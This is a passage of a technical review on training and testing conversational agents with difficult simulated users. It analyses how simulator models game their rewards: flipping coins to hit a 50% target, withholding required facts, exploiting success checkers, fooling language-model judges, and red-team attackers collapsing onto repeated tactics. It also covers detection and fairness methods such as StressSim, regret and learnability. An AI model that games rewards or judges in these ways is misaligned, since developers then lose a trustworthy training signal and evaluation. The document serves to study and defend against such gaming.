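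| Contradicting itself | "You wanted the same day, so I've found a flight at 17:10." | "I told you the day after." | No booking fits both statements |
| Leaving early | "I can cancel this and book a new flight. Shall I go ahead?" | "Forget it. Bye." | The conversation ends before the booking |
| Refusing every offer | "I can't change this ticket, but I can cancel it and book another." | "No. What else can you do?" | Nothing else can work, and her instruction lets her accept this |
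| Exploiting the success checker | "Shall I tell you what each choice would save?" | "Yes, in whole dollars, please." | It correctly answers 54 and 42, but the program looks for 54.04 and 41.64 |

A real customer could say any of these things. Phan and colleagues deliberately train their simulator to shift its requirements and to give unhelpful answers to clarifying questions. But they require that the user have any information it withholds, and that an impossible request conflict with a stated policy, so the agent has grounds for declining it. The wording of one reply therefore can't prove cheating, which depends on whether a competent agent could still have succeeded.

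*UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the agent the same, changed only the simulated user, and compared conversations with and without each kind of user error. The agent's pass rate was 0.515 lower when the user departed from its goal, but only 0.04 lower when the user revealed information too early, a far more common error. If the errors caused these differences, a simulator that earns one point per failure would gain about half a point per conversation by abandoning its goal, and would have little reason to stop revealing information too early.

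Pushing a simulator to be more difficult can make it break rules more often, even when only its prompt changes. StressSim, the search method in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, penalizes invalid conversations. When the researchers cut the penalty's weight from 10 to 2, the share of first attempts that followed the rules fell from 98% to 90%. In their instructions to the judge, they single out one trick, in which the user reveals the required facts but avoids making any realistic progress.

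### What SEAD measured

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation of SEAD in which Dai and colleagues trained the simulated restaurant owner along with the agent. They report that the owner then accepted or refused regardless of what the agent did, forcing the success rate towards 50%. A purely zero-sum reward would push success towards zero, so the drift towards 50% suggests that the owner was rewarded for hitting that target. This is an example of collapse toward unrealistic difficulty, in which a simulator trained to be hard ends up behaving in extreme ways and ignoring the agent. Simulator collapse is a different failure, in which the agent overfits to one frozen simulator.

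The ablation measures how much training with the learning owner hurt the agent, but it does not identify the cause. The agent's completion rate was 35.2%, 12.5 points lower than with the frozen owner. GPT-5.1, using human-annotated examples, rated the trained owner's humanness at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the frozen owner in the full system. If each completion rate came from 1,000 calls, the 12.5-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, though another training run might give a different gap.

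Neither result shows that the owner's decision had stopped depending on the agent, since an owner can sound unnatural and still respond to a good argument. The 35.2% completion rate doesn't show this either. If the test used the trained owner, the rate is well below 50%, and if it used the frozen owner, the rate describes only the agent.

The agent also became worse at estimating the owner's cooperation, emotion and trust, with an accuracy of 0.156 compared with 0.450 for the agent trained with the frozen owner. Both agents would have scored at least 0.5 by always guessing the middle of each scale, so something besides an unpredictable owner was probably wrong with the estimates in both cases.

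The trained owner's indifference to the agent is plausible but unproven. Dai and colleagues tested their frozen owner with excellent, trained and poor agents, but they rated how human the owner seemed, not how often it accepted. Recording the trained owner's acceptance rate with the same three kinds of agent would settle the question.

### A user that flips a coin

A target success rate discourages users who always refuse, but not users who accept at random. Under the target reward 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, a user who decides by flipping a fair coin has a success rate p of 0.5 with every agent, even one that sends blank messages, and earns the maximum reward of 1. Estimating p from four conversations lowers the average reward to 0.625, but no other user can average more. A user who judges the agent fairly has to keep adjusting as the agent improves, but one who flips a coin doesn't. Flipping a coin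 is also easy to learn, because a language model already samples its words at random and only has to make "yes" and "no" equally likely.

To find the effect on the agent, let S be the gradient of the log probability of everything the agent wrote in a conversation, which is the direction that makes those words more likely. With REINFORCE and an average reward of ½, the expected update is the average of (R − ½)·S. The coin doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

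E[(R − ½) · S] = E[R − ½] · E[S] = 0.

Subtracting a different constant from the reward would change nothing, because E[S] is also zero. The probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1, so the agent can't make all of them more likely. GRPO gives the same result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that coin-flip rewards produce advantages distributed symmetrically around zero.

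Individual updates are not zero, however. The measure behind Guo and colleagues' argument for aiming at one half captures the size of these updates, not whether they point in a useful direction, so the coin scores as high on it as any user can.

Suppose the agent uses a careful and a careless opening equally often:

| Simulated user | Success with careful opening | Success with careless opening | Overall success | Mixed groups of four | Expected gradient |
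|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the agent | 70% | 30% | 50% | 87.5% | 0.1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 0 |

The gradient with respect to the log odds of the careful opening is the difference in success multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is how often the agent uses that opening. For the responsive user, this is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The two users have the same overall success rate and the same share of mixed groups, which are the figures a developer is most likely to watch.

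In practice, training with such a user would still have some effect on the agent. Chen and colleagues show that under random rewards, clipping makes a model more deterministic without giving it a useful signal. A KL penalty would pull the agent back towards its reference model and could undo earlier learning, because no reward would oppose it. Random rewards have sometimes raised mathematics scores, but such a gain can't come from information about the user.

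A database check stops the user from declaring success, but the user can still ruin a random share w of conversations by withholding a fact. If the agent succeeds in a share a of the others, its overall success rate is p = a(1 − w). As a rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the user can hold p at 0.5 by raising w from 17% to 44%. The agent still learns from the remaining conversations, but when w is 44%, its expected gradient is 44% smaller than if the user ruined none.

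The closest published parallel is a theoretical exploit described by Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, where a model plants bugs in software and also learns to repair them. The model earns the most for planting bugs that it can repair, but only rarely. Wei and colleagues point out that it could instead write a test that passes at random with exactly the probability that earns the most. Requiring the test to give the same result each time for the same code wouldn't prevent this, because the test could calculate its result from a scrambled version of that code. *CompassPlay* (2026) suggests a reward based on the direction in which a task changes the model that attempts it. In principle, a simulated user that decided outcomes at random would gain nothing from this reward on average.

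### Impossible tasks and pointless ones

Models that write tasks for other models have produced tasks close to the coin flip. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, had a proposer write short Python programs and a solver predict their output. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. With a filter that accepted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards.

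In two of those combinations, the solver earned reward only for the real output but still failed, because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on random hashing, number formatting or side effects. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language where every program has one definite output, those two combinations didn't collapse. A proposer can cheat only if the environment allows ambiguity, and conversation allows a lot of it.

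In a related failure, the task writer in *SCOPE* (2026) drifted into generic tasks unrelated to its source document. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) also reports that rewarding difficulty alone often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Acikgoz and colleagues try to screen out such tasks by withholding the reward when every attempt fails, but a coin-flipping user would usually pass that test because some attempts would succeed by chance.

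Solvable tasks can be useless too. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent theorems and another to prove them, with a computer checking every proof. The inventor earned nothing for theorems the prover never proved. When it was otherwise rewarded only for difficulty, nearly all its theorems ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became almost ten times longer.

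This inventor supplied more provable theorems than one also rewarded for clarity and relevance, but the solver learned slightly less from them. Its projected success on the target problems was 65.5% instead of 67.1%. An inventor that didn't learn at all did worse than both. Wei and colleagues use the term "tunnel vision" for this kind of strategy, in which the task writer keeps tasks at the desired difficulty by adjusting a single feature. A simulated customer could do the same by adding more and more items to an order.

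### Fooled checkers and repeated attacks

Success checkers can become less reliable as tasks get harder. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites two systems that generate their own questions and answers. As the question writers improved, the estimated accuracy of the answers fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero and from 72% to 61% in VisPlay, so solvers were denied reward for correct answers more often. The drop may come from harder questions being harder to label rather than from exploitation, but a question writer rewarded for failures benefits in both cases.

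Adversarial testing, in which an attacker model tries to make another model misbehave, gives clearer examples. The attacker's goals are malicious, but its reward resembles that of an adversarial simulated user. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, attackers trained directly against one automatic detector typically produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking.

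Attackers also repeat themselves. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much of its original variety an attacker retained over 24 rounds of training. By round 12, the score was 0.496 against a frozen defender and 0.891 against one that was also learning. The learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those that resembled earlier failures, so a reward for success alone kept favouring the same patterns. Tava notes that this leaves the defender with fewer kinds of failure to learn from.

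### How to detect a cheating user

Developers can't detect cheating from the agent's success rate alone. In the telephone-support tasks of UserProxyBench, the same agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users, whose own behaviour scored 0.474 and 0.737. Developers can learn more by having a saved copy of the simulated user talk to a deliberately bad agent and a strong one. The success rates in the table are invented.

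| Simulated user | Bad agent | Agent in training | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult but fair | 5% | 50% | 85% |
| Always withholds a required fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ruins 40% of conversations at random | 6% | 48% | 57% |

The bad agent's success reveals the coin flip, because it shows that the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent does. The strong agent's results distinguish the user in the bottom row from the fair one, which it otherwise closely resembles. With 100 conversations per agent, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is at most about 7 percentage points, so this test can detect only large effects.

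A more direct test of dependence keeps the conversation the same up to the user's decision and changes only the agent's last message, for example from a good offer to a rude refusal. If the user accepts equally often in both cases, its decision isn't a response to the offer. Developers should also check that their tests catch known faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) plants such faults in simulators, including a user who stays dissatisfied with work that meets every requirement. A user that decides at random would serve the same purpose.

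If the strong agent succeeds, the task is possible. If it fails, the user may be cheating or may have found a real weakness. StressSim shows that real difficulty can be specific to one agent. With an ordinary simulated user, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a pass^4 of 0.296 on retail tasks, and prompts designed to defeat two smaller models barely changed the score (0.264 and 0.304). Prompts designed to defeat GPT-5.6 Sol lowered it to 0.112. If the simulated user had made the tasks impossible, all three models' scores would have dropped by similar amounts.

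Repetition is a weaker sign of cheating. If a simulated user ends most failed conversations with the same refusal, across many tasks and agents, it has probably found a reply that makes the agent fail whatever the agent does. But a user may also repeat a tactic because the agent still hasn't learned to handle it.

People should therefore read a random sample of the failed conversations and judge whether a competent agent could have succeeded. If they read 50 and find no cheating, the true rate among failures is probably below about 6%. At least two people should read each conversation, because annotators can disagree. Two annotators who checked 100 StressSim conversations agreed well on whether each conversation was valid overall (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but less well on whether the user had supplied all the required information (kappa 0.53).

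## How can a difficult simulated user be kept fair?

A difficult simulated user is fair if it follows the rules set for it and a competent agent could still serve it. Developers can check every conversation and reject those in which the user broke the rules. They can also give the simulator no reward for users whom no agent could serve.

### StressSim: a search limited to valid users

StressSim, the method in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, dates from October 2026. It searches for the hardest valid user for one agent on one task. Three language-model components play the user:

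- A goal tracker splits the user's instruction into subgoals. As the conversation goes on, it marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
- A planner reads the goal, the conversation and the tracker's list, then decides what the user does next: what to reveal or ask, in what tone, whether to make a mistake, and whether to stop.
- An utterance generator turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan.

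The search rewrites the planner's instructions without changing any model's weights. The instructions can describe tactics, such as holding back a detail until the agent asks for it, but not facts about the task, which the program supplies separately.

A conversation is valid if it passes six checks, all performed by language models. The first, information coverage, requires the user to state or confirm every item the agent needs. An item doesn't count if only the agent mentioned it. The other five checks concern behaviour.

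| Judgement | The user passes if it |
|---|---|
| Natural | Sounds like a plausible customer and not like someone testing software |
| Self-consistent | Doesn't contradict its earlier constraints or goals |
| Progressive | Doesn't deliberately block progress once things are reasonably clear |
| Non-repetitive | Doesn't keep repeating a request, correction or complaint |
| Goal-seeking | Is genuinely trying to achieve its goal |

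These six checks cover most of the ways a simulated user can cheat, but a customer who asks for savings in whole dollars when the success checker looks for exact cents would pass them all. The behavioural judge also has to infer the user's goal from what the user says in the conversation, because the judge's published prompt doesn't include the user's instruction.

Each conversation gets the score

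−(share of subtasks the agent completed) − β · (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid).

With β set to 5, the worst possible valid conversation scores −1 and the best possible invalid one scores −5. The search then works like selective breeding:

1. A language model writes several versions of the planner's instructions.
2. Each version plays the user in a conversation with the agent and receives a score.
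3. The best valid versions become parents. A language model reads their scores, conversations and validity failures, and writes new variants.
4. The program removes exact duplicates, tests the variants and keeps the best of the old and new versions.

The search runs for four rounds and uses 20 conversations per task. The researchers then tested each agent in five new conversations per task. They discarded invalid conversations and tried again, up to 15 times, so only valid ones count towards the success rates. Here are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash on tau-bench retail, with the four behaviours from Shim and colleagues for comparison:

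| Simulated user | Average success | pass^4 | Valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% | 0.320 | 96% |
| Impatience | 60.8% | 0.392 | 92% |
| Incomplete messages | 57.2% | 0.144 | 92% |
| Small talk | 62.0% | 0.296 | 66% |
| Unavailable service | 54.4% | 0.200 | 80% |
| StressSim | 38.4% | 0.100 | 100% |

The right-hand column is what the researchers call initial goal alignment. For StressSim it ranged from 90% to 100% across three agents and three sets of tasks, similar to the standard user's 86% to 100%. The main results cover GPT-5.4 nano, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The abstract instead highlights Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 62% fall in pass^4 comes from a separate test of whether prompts transfer between agents.

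StressSim's search doesn't always find the hardest valid user. On MultiWOZ, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a pass^4 of 0.620 with StressSim but 0.160 with the handwritten user who asks for unavailable services. That user's first attempts were valid 98% of the time. Twenty conversations may be too few for the search to discover a tactic that a person can write down. Doubling the number of conversations to 40 on tau-bench retail left pass^4 at 0.100, though the chance of at least one success in four attempts fell from 0.668 to 0.568.

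The published conversations include clear agent errors. In one, the customer picks a replacement for a broken office chair, but the agent enters the broken chair as its own replacement. In another, the agent says that it has submitted a return but never calls the tool. A third case is less clear. After booking a restaurant for Sunday, the user asks what time is available after 16:45 on Monday, meaning a train it hasn't mentioned yet. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday. The question was ambiguous, but the agent would have kept the booking if it had asked what the user meant.

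StressSim tests agents but doesn't train them. Prompts designed to defeat one agent can have no effect on another, so training with StressSim would require a new search for prompts each time the agent had changed enough that the old ones stopped working. For 1,000 tasks, each search would take 20,000 conversations.

### How reliable are the judges?

The strength of the validity penalty, β, may matter less than the accuracy of the judge. When β was raised from 2 to 10 on MultiWOZ, valid first attempts rose by 8 percentage points and pass^4 rose from 0.340 to 0.420. But the published algorithm scores each prompt on one conversation, and any β above 1 ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one, so this change can't affect the ranking. It could still affect the language model that writes the variants, which receives the scores. If the validity rates come from one conversation for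 each of the 50 tasks, they differ by only four conversations, which could easily be chance.

Two people checked the judge on 100 conversations. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge accepted 51 of them, of which one annotator considered five invalid and the other three. So perhaps 6 to 10% of accepted conversations are invalid. That is too few to explain the fall in pass^4. If 10% of conversations failed because of an undetected user error, a pass^4 of 0.320 would fall to about 0.320 × 0.9⁴ = 0.21, well above the observed 0.100.

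Language-model judges can miss a simulated user's failure to perform a required action. *UserProxyBench* counts a simulated user as faithful in a conversation only if a language model judges that it met every criterion drawn from its instructions. In the telephone-support tasks, a program can also check whether the user performed the required actions on the mock phone. The program found 54 conversations with a missing action, and the language model had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them. In one conversation, the user says it is turning off airplane mode but never does. A program should make such checks wherever the environment records what the user did.

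Developers also need to check conversations in which the agent succeeds. In UserProxyBench, 24.4% of successful conversations contained a violation by the simulated user, most often giving information too early. When the user did this, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. Training on these conversations would reward the agent for investigating less.

A judge can also miss whole categories of fault. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten faults in simulated users who commissioned work such as web apps and design files. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of them. All three missed a user that favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for users told to approve broken work than for normal users. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers developed them in response to the same gaps, so new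 faults would be a better test.

Listing specific errors for the judge may help. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, gives its judge the full conversation, the agent's tool calls and a list of five kinds of user error that can corrupt a result. One is hanging up in the same turn as giving a crucial detail, which leaves the agent no time to act. Another is repeating a request the agent has already carried out. If the agent then changes the database a second time, the final comparison fails.

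The error rate of an ordinary simulated user can serve as a baseline for a more difficult one. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), human annotators reviewed 194 conversations, and only 4 (about 2%) contained simulated-user errors that could prevent success. If the same check found such errors in 10% of conversations with a user that had been made harder, the added difficulty would be the likely cause.

Training a simulator against a judge puts more pressure on the judge than testing does. Suppose the simulator earns 1 when the agent fails in a conversation the judge accepts, and −β when the judge rejects the conversation. If the judge catches a share d of invalid conversations, a user who always makes the task impossible earns an average of

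(1 − d) − dβ.

In UserProxyBench, the judge caught 31 of the 54 missing actions, so the detection rate d was about 0.57. With no penalty, the cheating user would get a reward of 0.43, more than the 0.40 a fair user would get if the agent succeeded 60% of the time. With the penalty weight β at 5, the cheating user would get −2.4. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a judge that misses cheating at random, but not for one that never detects a particular form of cheating, because d is then zero for that form and training will favour it.

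### Comparing two agents with the same user

The simulator can be rewarded for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the current agent's score. If a user is impossible to satisfy, both scores are zero and so is the regret. This removes the incentive to create impossible users, even if no judge recognizes that they are impossible.

The best achievable score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three models. An adversary builds an environment, such as a maze. The protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist, a second agent, both try to solve it. The regret is

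regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist),

where θ is the environment and U_θ is an agent's score in it. The adversary and the antagonist try to raise the regret, and the protagonist tries to lower it. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the adversary earns nothing. It earns the most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. An antagonist that earns more for finishing quickly also gives the adversary a reason to choose the easiest of these, so the mazes become harder gradually.

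The guarantee follows from treating the adversary and the antagonist as one player:

1. This combined player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum.
2. Assume the game has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and that the adversary and the antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can.
3. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that the protagonist's policy makes its greatest possible regret as small as it can be:

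π_protagonist ∈ argmin over π of max over θ and π′ of [U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)].

The maximum is taken over every possible antagonist π′, so regret measures the protagonist against the best possible agent in each environment. Suppose that outcomes are either success or failure, and that one policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy has zero regret everywhere, while any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of 1 there. The minimax-regret policy must therefore succeed in every solvable environment. In conversations, this means the agent would learn to serve every user who can be served.

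Training isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. If the adversary and antagonist each do their best separately but not jointly, a weaker guarantee holds. The protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, because it could always copy the antagonist and reduce the regret to zero.

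In the maze tests, agents trained with PAIRED, which uses a regret-maximising adversary, did best. They solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials and an unfamiliar maze in 18%. Agents trained against a purely zero-sum adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

With simulated users, the second agent would talk to the same user as the agent in training. Both would fail with the Mia who never identifies herself, so her regret is zero. A user who decides whether to accept by flipping a coin also has zero regret, because both agents succeed half the time. Regret works better in this case than rewarding a 50% success rate, which gives the coin-flipping user the maximum reward.

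To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. This can overstate regret when users behave randomly. With four conversations, an antagonist facing the coin-flipping user has a 15 in 16 chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret is 15/16 − 1/2, or about 0.44. For random users, the estimate should compare the two agents' averages instead.

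### When regret gives the wrong answer

A weak antagonist makes the measured regret too low. Suppose a perfect agent would succeed with some user 90% of the time, but the antagonist and the agent in training both succeed 10% of the time. The measured regret is zero, so the simulator gets no reward for finding a real weakness. Dennis and colleagues worried that the antagonist might stop improving, and tried replacing it with the best member of a population. This did worse than the original method, possibly because the adversary could no longer coordinate with one fixed antagonist.

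In conversation, unlike in mazes, a simulated user and an antagonist that share a reward could develop a private code, such as a greeting that reveals whether the user will accept a cancellation. The antagonist would then outperform the protagonist without being better at serving customers. A strong frozen model would be a safer reference agent, since it can't learn a code. But once the agent in training is as good as the frozen model with every user, the simulator can no longer earn a positive reward.

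Some regret can't be reduced. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average and the regret is 1. In ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, where the agent can't improve, even if the agent could still improve in ordinary mazes. The paper calls this regret stagnation.

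Two versions of Mia could cause the same problem. They say the same things, but one accepts only the morning flight and the other only the evening flight, and both leave if the agent asks which one they want. An agent that knew which Mia it was serving would always succeed. A real agent has to guess, so its regret relative to that agent is 0.5 with each Mia, however well it is trained. Its regret is zero relative to a reference agent that also has to guess.

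ReMiDi, a remedy from Beukman and colleagues, trains the agent until its worst-case regret can't fall any further. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the environments used so far and starts a new adversary on the remaining situations. A simpler remedy for simulated users is to require them to answer direct questions about anything the agent needs to know.

Researchers have also tried to estimate regret without a second agent. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) uses the difference between the rewards an agent receives and those it predicted, or between its best score so far and its prediction. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these estimates in a robot-navigation task. The estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so much of the training went to levels the agent had already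 mastered. Training on true regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it. Estimates that rely on an agent's predictions can also give impossible levels high scores if the predictions are too optimistic, so *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) adds a check that the level is solvable.

Developers also cannot assume that every user is solvable. Under that assumption, the best achievable success rate is always 1, so the regret is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This is the same as the zero-sum reward, which is highest for impossible users.

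### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues instead choose levels by learnability, defined as

p(1 − p).

In the formula p(1 − p), p can be read as the agent's chance of experiencing a success and 1 − p as how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance that Guo and colleagues use to argue for aiming at a 50% success rate, where it peaks at 0.25. Calculating it doesn't require a reference agent.

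The method periodically tests the agent on random levels, 5,000 by default, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels then come from this set, and the other half are new random ones. This beat the regret-based methods in four maze and navigation environments, including on each agent's own worst levels. But those simulations run very quickly. Testing 5,000 candidate simulated users with eight conversations each would take 40,000 conversations every time the program refreshed the set.

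The table compares the rewards on four invented users. It also includes a common reward, described in *CompassPlay*, that equals 1 − p but is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed.

| Simulated user | Current agent | Reference agent | Zero-sum: 1 − p | Regret | Learnability | 1 − p, if some attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very hard but solvable | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.09 | **0.90** |
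| Moderately hard | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.50 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The zero-sum reward is highest for the impossible user. Regret is highest for the very hard user, with whom the agent can improve most in the long run. Learnability is highest for the moderately hard user, with whom the agent is most likely to learn something now. With four rollouts per group, 88% of groups contain both successes and failures with the moderately hard user, compared with 34% with the very hard user. An agent that trained only with the very hard user would get little practice at succeeding.

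High regret doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also notes. If the reference agent succeeds with a user 90% of the time and the current agent never does, the regret is 0.9, higher than for any user in the table. But all of the current agent's rollouts fail, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO.

Learnability has the opposite weakness, because the coin-flipping user gets the maximum score. It also can't be used to detect a user who ruins 40% of conversations at random. If the current agent succeeds with that user 48% of the time and a strong agent 57%, learnability is still 0.25, but regret is only 0.09. A designer could use regret to rule out unfair users and learnability to choose among the rest.

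Both scores are noisy when there are few conversations. With four conversations per agent, the standard error of the regret is about 0.25 for the very hard user and 0.29 for the moderately hard one. Their true regrets differ by only 0.30, so the estimates would often rank the two users in the wrong order. Averaging over similar users, such as those with the same behaviour, would give steadier estimates.

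The evidence for aiming at intermediate difficulty is mixed. *SPICE* (2025), which trains a language model to write questions in one role and answer them in another, found that a reward peaking at 50% success beat three other rewards. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a reward with the same peak lowered final accuracy by 2%. There is a proof that maximizing p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, maximizes expected improvement, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) notes that it applies to REINFORCE in a very simplified setting.

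### Filters or better rewards?

Validity filters and regret detect different faults. A filter may accept the customer who wants whole dollars because the request looks valid, but regret is near zero if the reference agent fails too. A user who makes up facts may produce high regret if those facts confuse only the current agent, but a filter can detect that they are made up.

Pu and colleagues compared reward design with filtering in an experiment on Python programs. The filter admitted only programs that gave the same output when run twice. For reward design, they varied whether the proposer's and solver's rewards used the program's real output. Without the real output, the solver earned reward for agreeing with its other attempts, and the proposer's reward used the output it had claimed for its program.

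| Rewards that use the real output | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 71% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's only | 67% | 0.2% |
| Solver's only | Not tested | 0.6% |
| Neither | 67% | 0.7% |

The filter kept training stable even when neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's used the real output, and no reward kept it stable without the filter. When there was no filter and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, training collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on a wrong answer.

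However, all these proposers had a zero-sum reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether regret or learnability could have replaced the filter.

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the faulty programs through. For this test, neither reward used the real output.

| Faulty programs admitted | Accuracy on the training task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

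Training showed signs of trouble well before accuracy collapsed. With 5% of faulty programs admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training data had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level, which hid the collapse on the main task. In another run, the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of faulty programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. This loss is much larger than the one in the table for the same 5%, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

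The judges of simulated users let through comparable shares of flawed conversations. StressSim's judge accepted 6 to 12% of the conversations that people called invalid, and UserProxyBench's judge accepted 43% of those with a missing action. These figures don't imply a collapse, because a customer-service agent's reward usually comes from a database rather than from agreement with itself, so an impossible user would mostly waste conversations. But a conversation can't be checked by running it twice and comparing the output, so a filter for simulated users will be less strict than the one that worked here.

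A strict filter also can't supply new tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the stored programs. Admitting faulty programs didn't help, and they attribute the shortage mainly to the proposer's failure to match the solver's level. They recommend adding outside tasks, which for a simulated user would mean new goals and kinds of customer.

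## How can a difficult simulated user be kept realistic?

A competent agent can serve some simulated users who are unlike any real customer. Suppose Mia gives each digit of her reservation number as an arithmetic puzzle. A strong agent would succeed with her, because she sticks to her goal, answers every question and supplies everything the agent needs. But an agent trained with her would mostly get better at arithmetic puzzles.

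A check for naturalness would reject that Mia. A simulator can also be unrealistic because it produces plausible conversations in the wrong proportions, which no check on a single conversation can catch. The judge's instructions in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* rightly let frustrated or confused users pass. But if every customer in training is furious, the agent may learn to apologize at length to people who only want a refund.

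*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured such a mismatch in chats between customers and merchants on a mobile app. Among real customers, 51.24% left their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the customers, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model.

### A penalty for distance from real users

In the earlier objective, Diff + λ · Real, designers can measure realism by the distance from real users. They then choose the simulator that maximizes

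average of Diff − β · KL(simulator ‖ real users),

where Diff is again how often the agent fails and the KL divergence compares the simulator's mix of behaviour with that of real users. If h(b) is the share of real users who show behaviour b, the best simulator shows it with a probability proportional to

h(b) · exp(Diff(b) / β).

The table applies this formula to four invented kinds of customer, all of them solvable.

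| Customer | Share of real customers | Agent fails | Share at β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when asked | 60% | 10% | 51% | 29% | 1% |
| Gives one detail per message | 30% | 40% | 34% | 40% | 12% |
| Complains before each answer | 9% | 60% | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| Brings up another trip after every answer | 1% | 90% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| Average failure rate | | 24% | 28% | 39% | 75% |

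With β at 0.3, difficult customers are more common than in reality, but ordinary ones are still a good part of the mix. Lowering β to 0.1 devotes most of the training to a type of customer who makes up only one in a hundred in reality. The mix changes abruptly because difficulty is in an exponent, so designers should choose β by looking at the mix it produces.

The optimum also changes as the agent learns. If the agent's failure rate for the customer with the other trips falls to 40%, that customer's share at β = 0.1 drops from 60% to 1%. A behaviour that no real user shows keeps a share of zero, however difficult it is.

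Nobody can write down the probability of everything real users might say, so each method needs a substitute for h.

### Learning from human turns

The most direct substitute is a language model trained to write what users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) took 384,336 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection, and trained a model to predict the user's messages, given a general summary of what the user wanted. Developers usually train models to predict the assistant's messages instead. Each conversation provides one training example per user message, plus one in which the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation.

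The larger model, UserLM-8b, starts from a raw pretrained model, which worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant. An AI-text detector, Pangram, rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for messages from GPT-4o acting as a user. UserLM-8b also stayed in its role more reliably than GPT-4o. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant, unsure, asks the user for the answer. UserLM-8b avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

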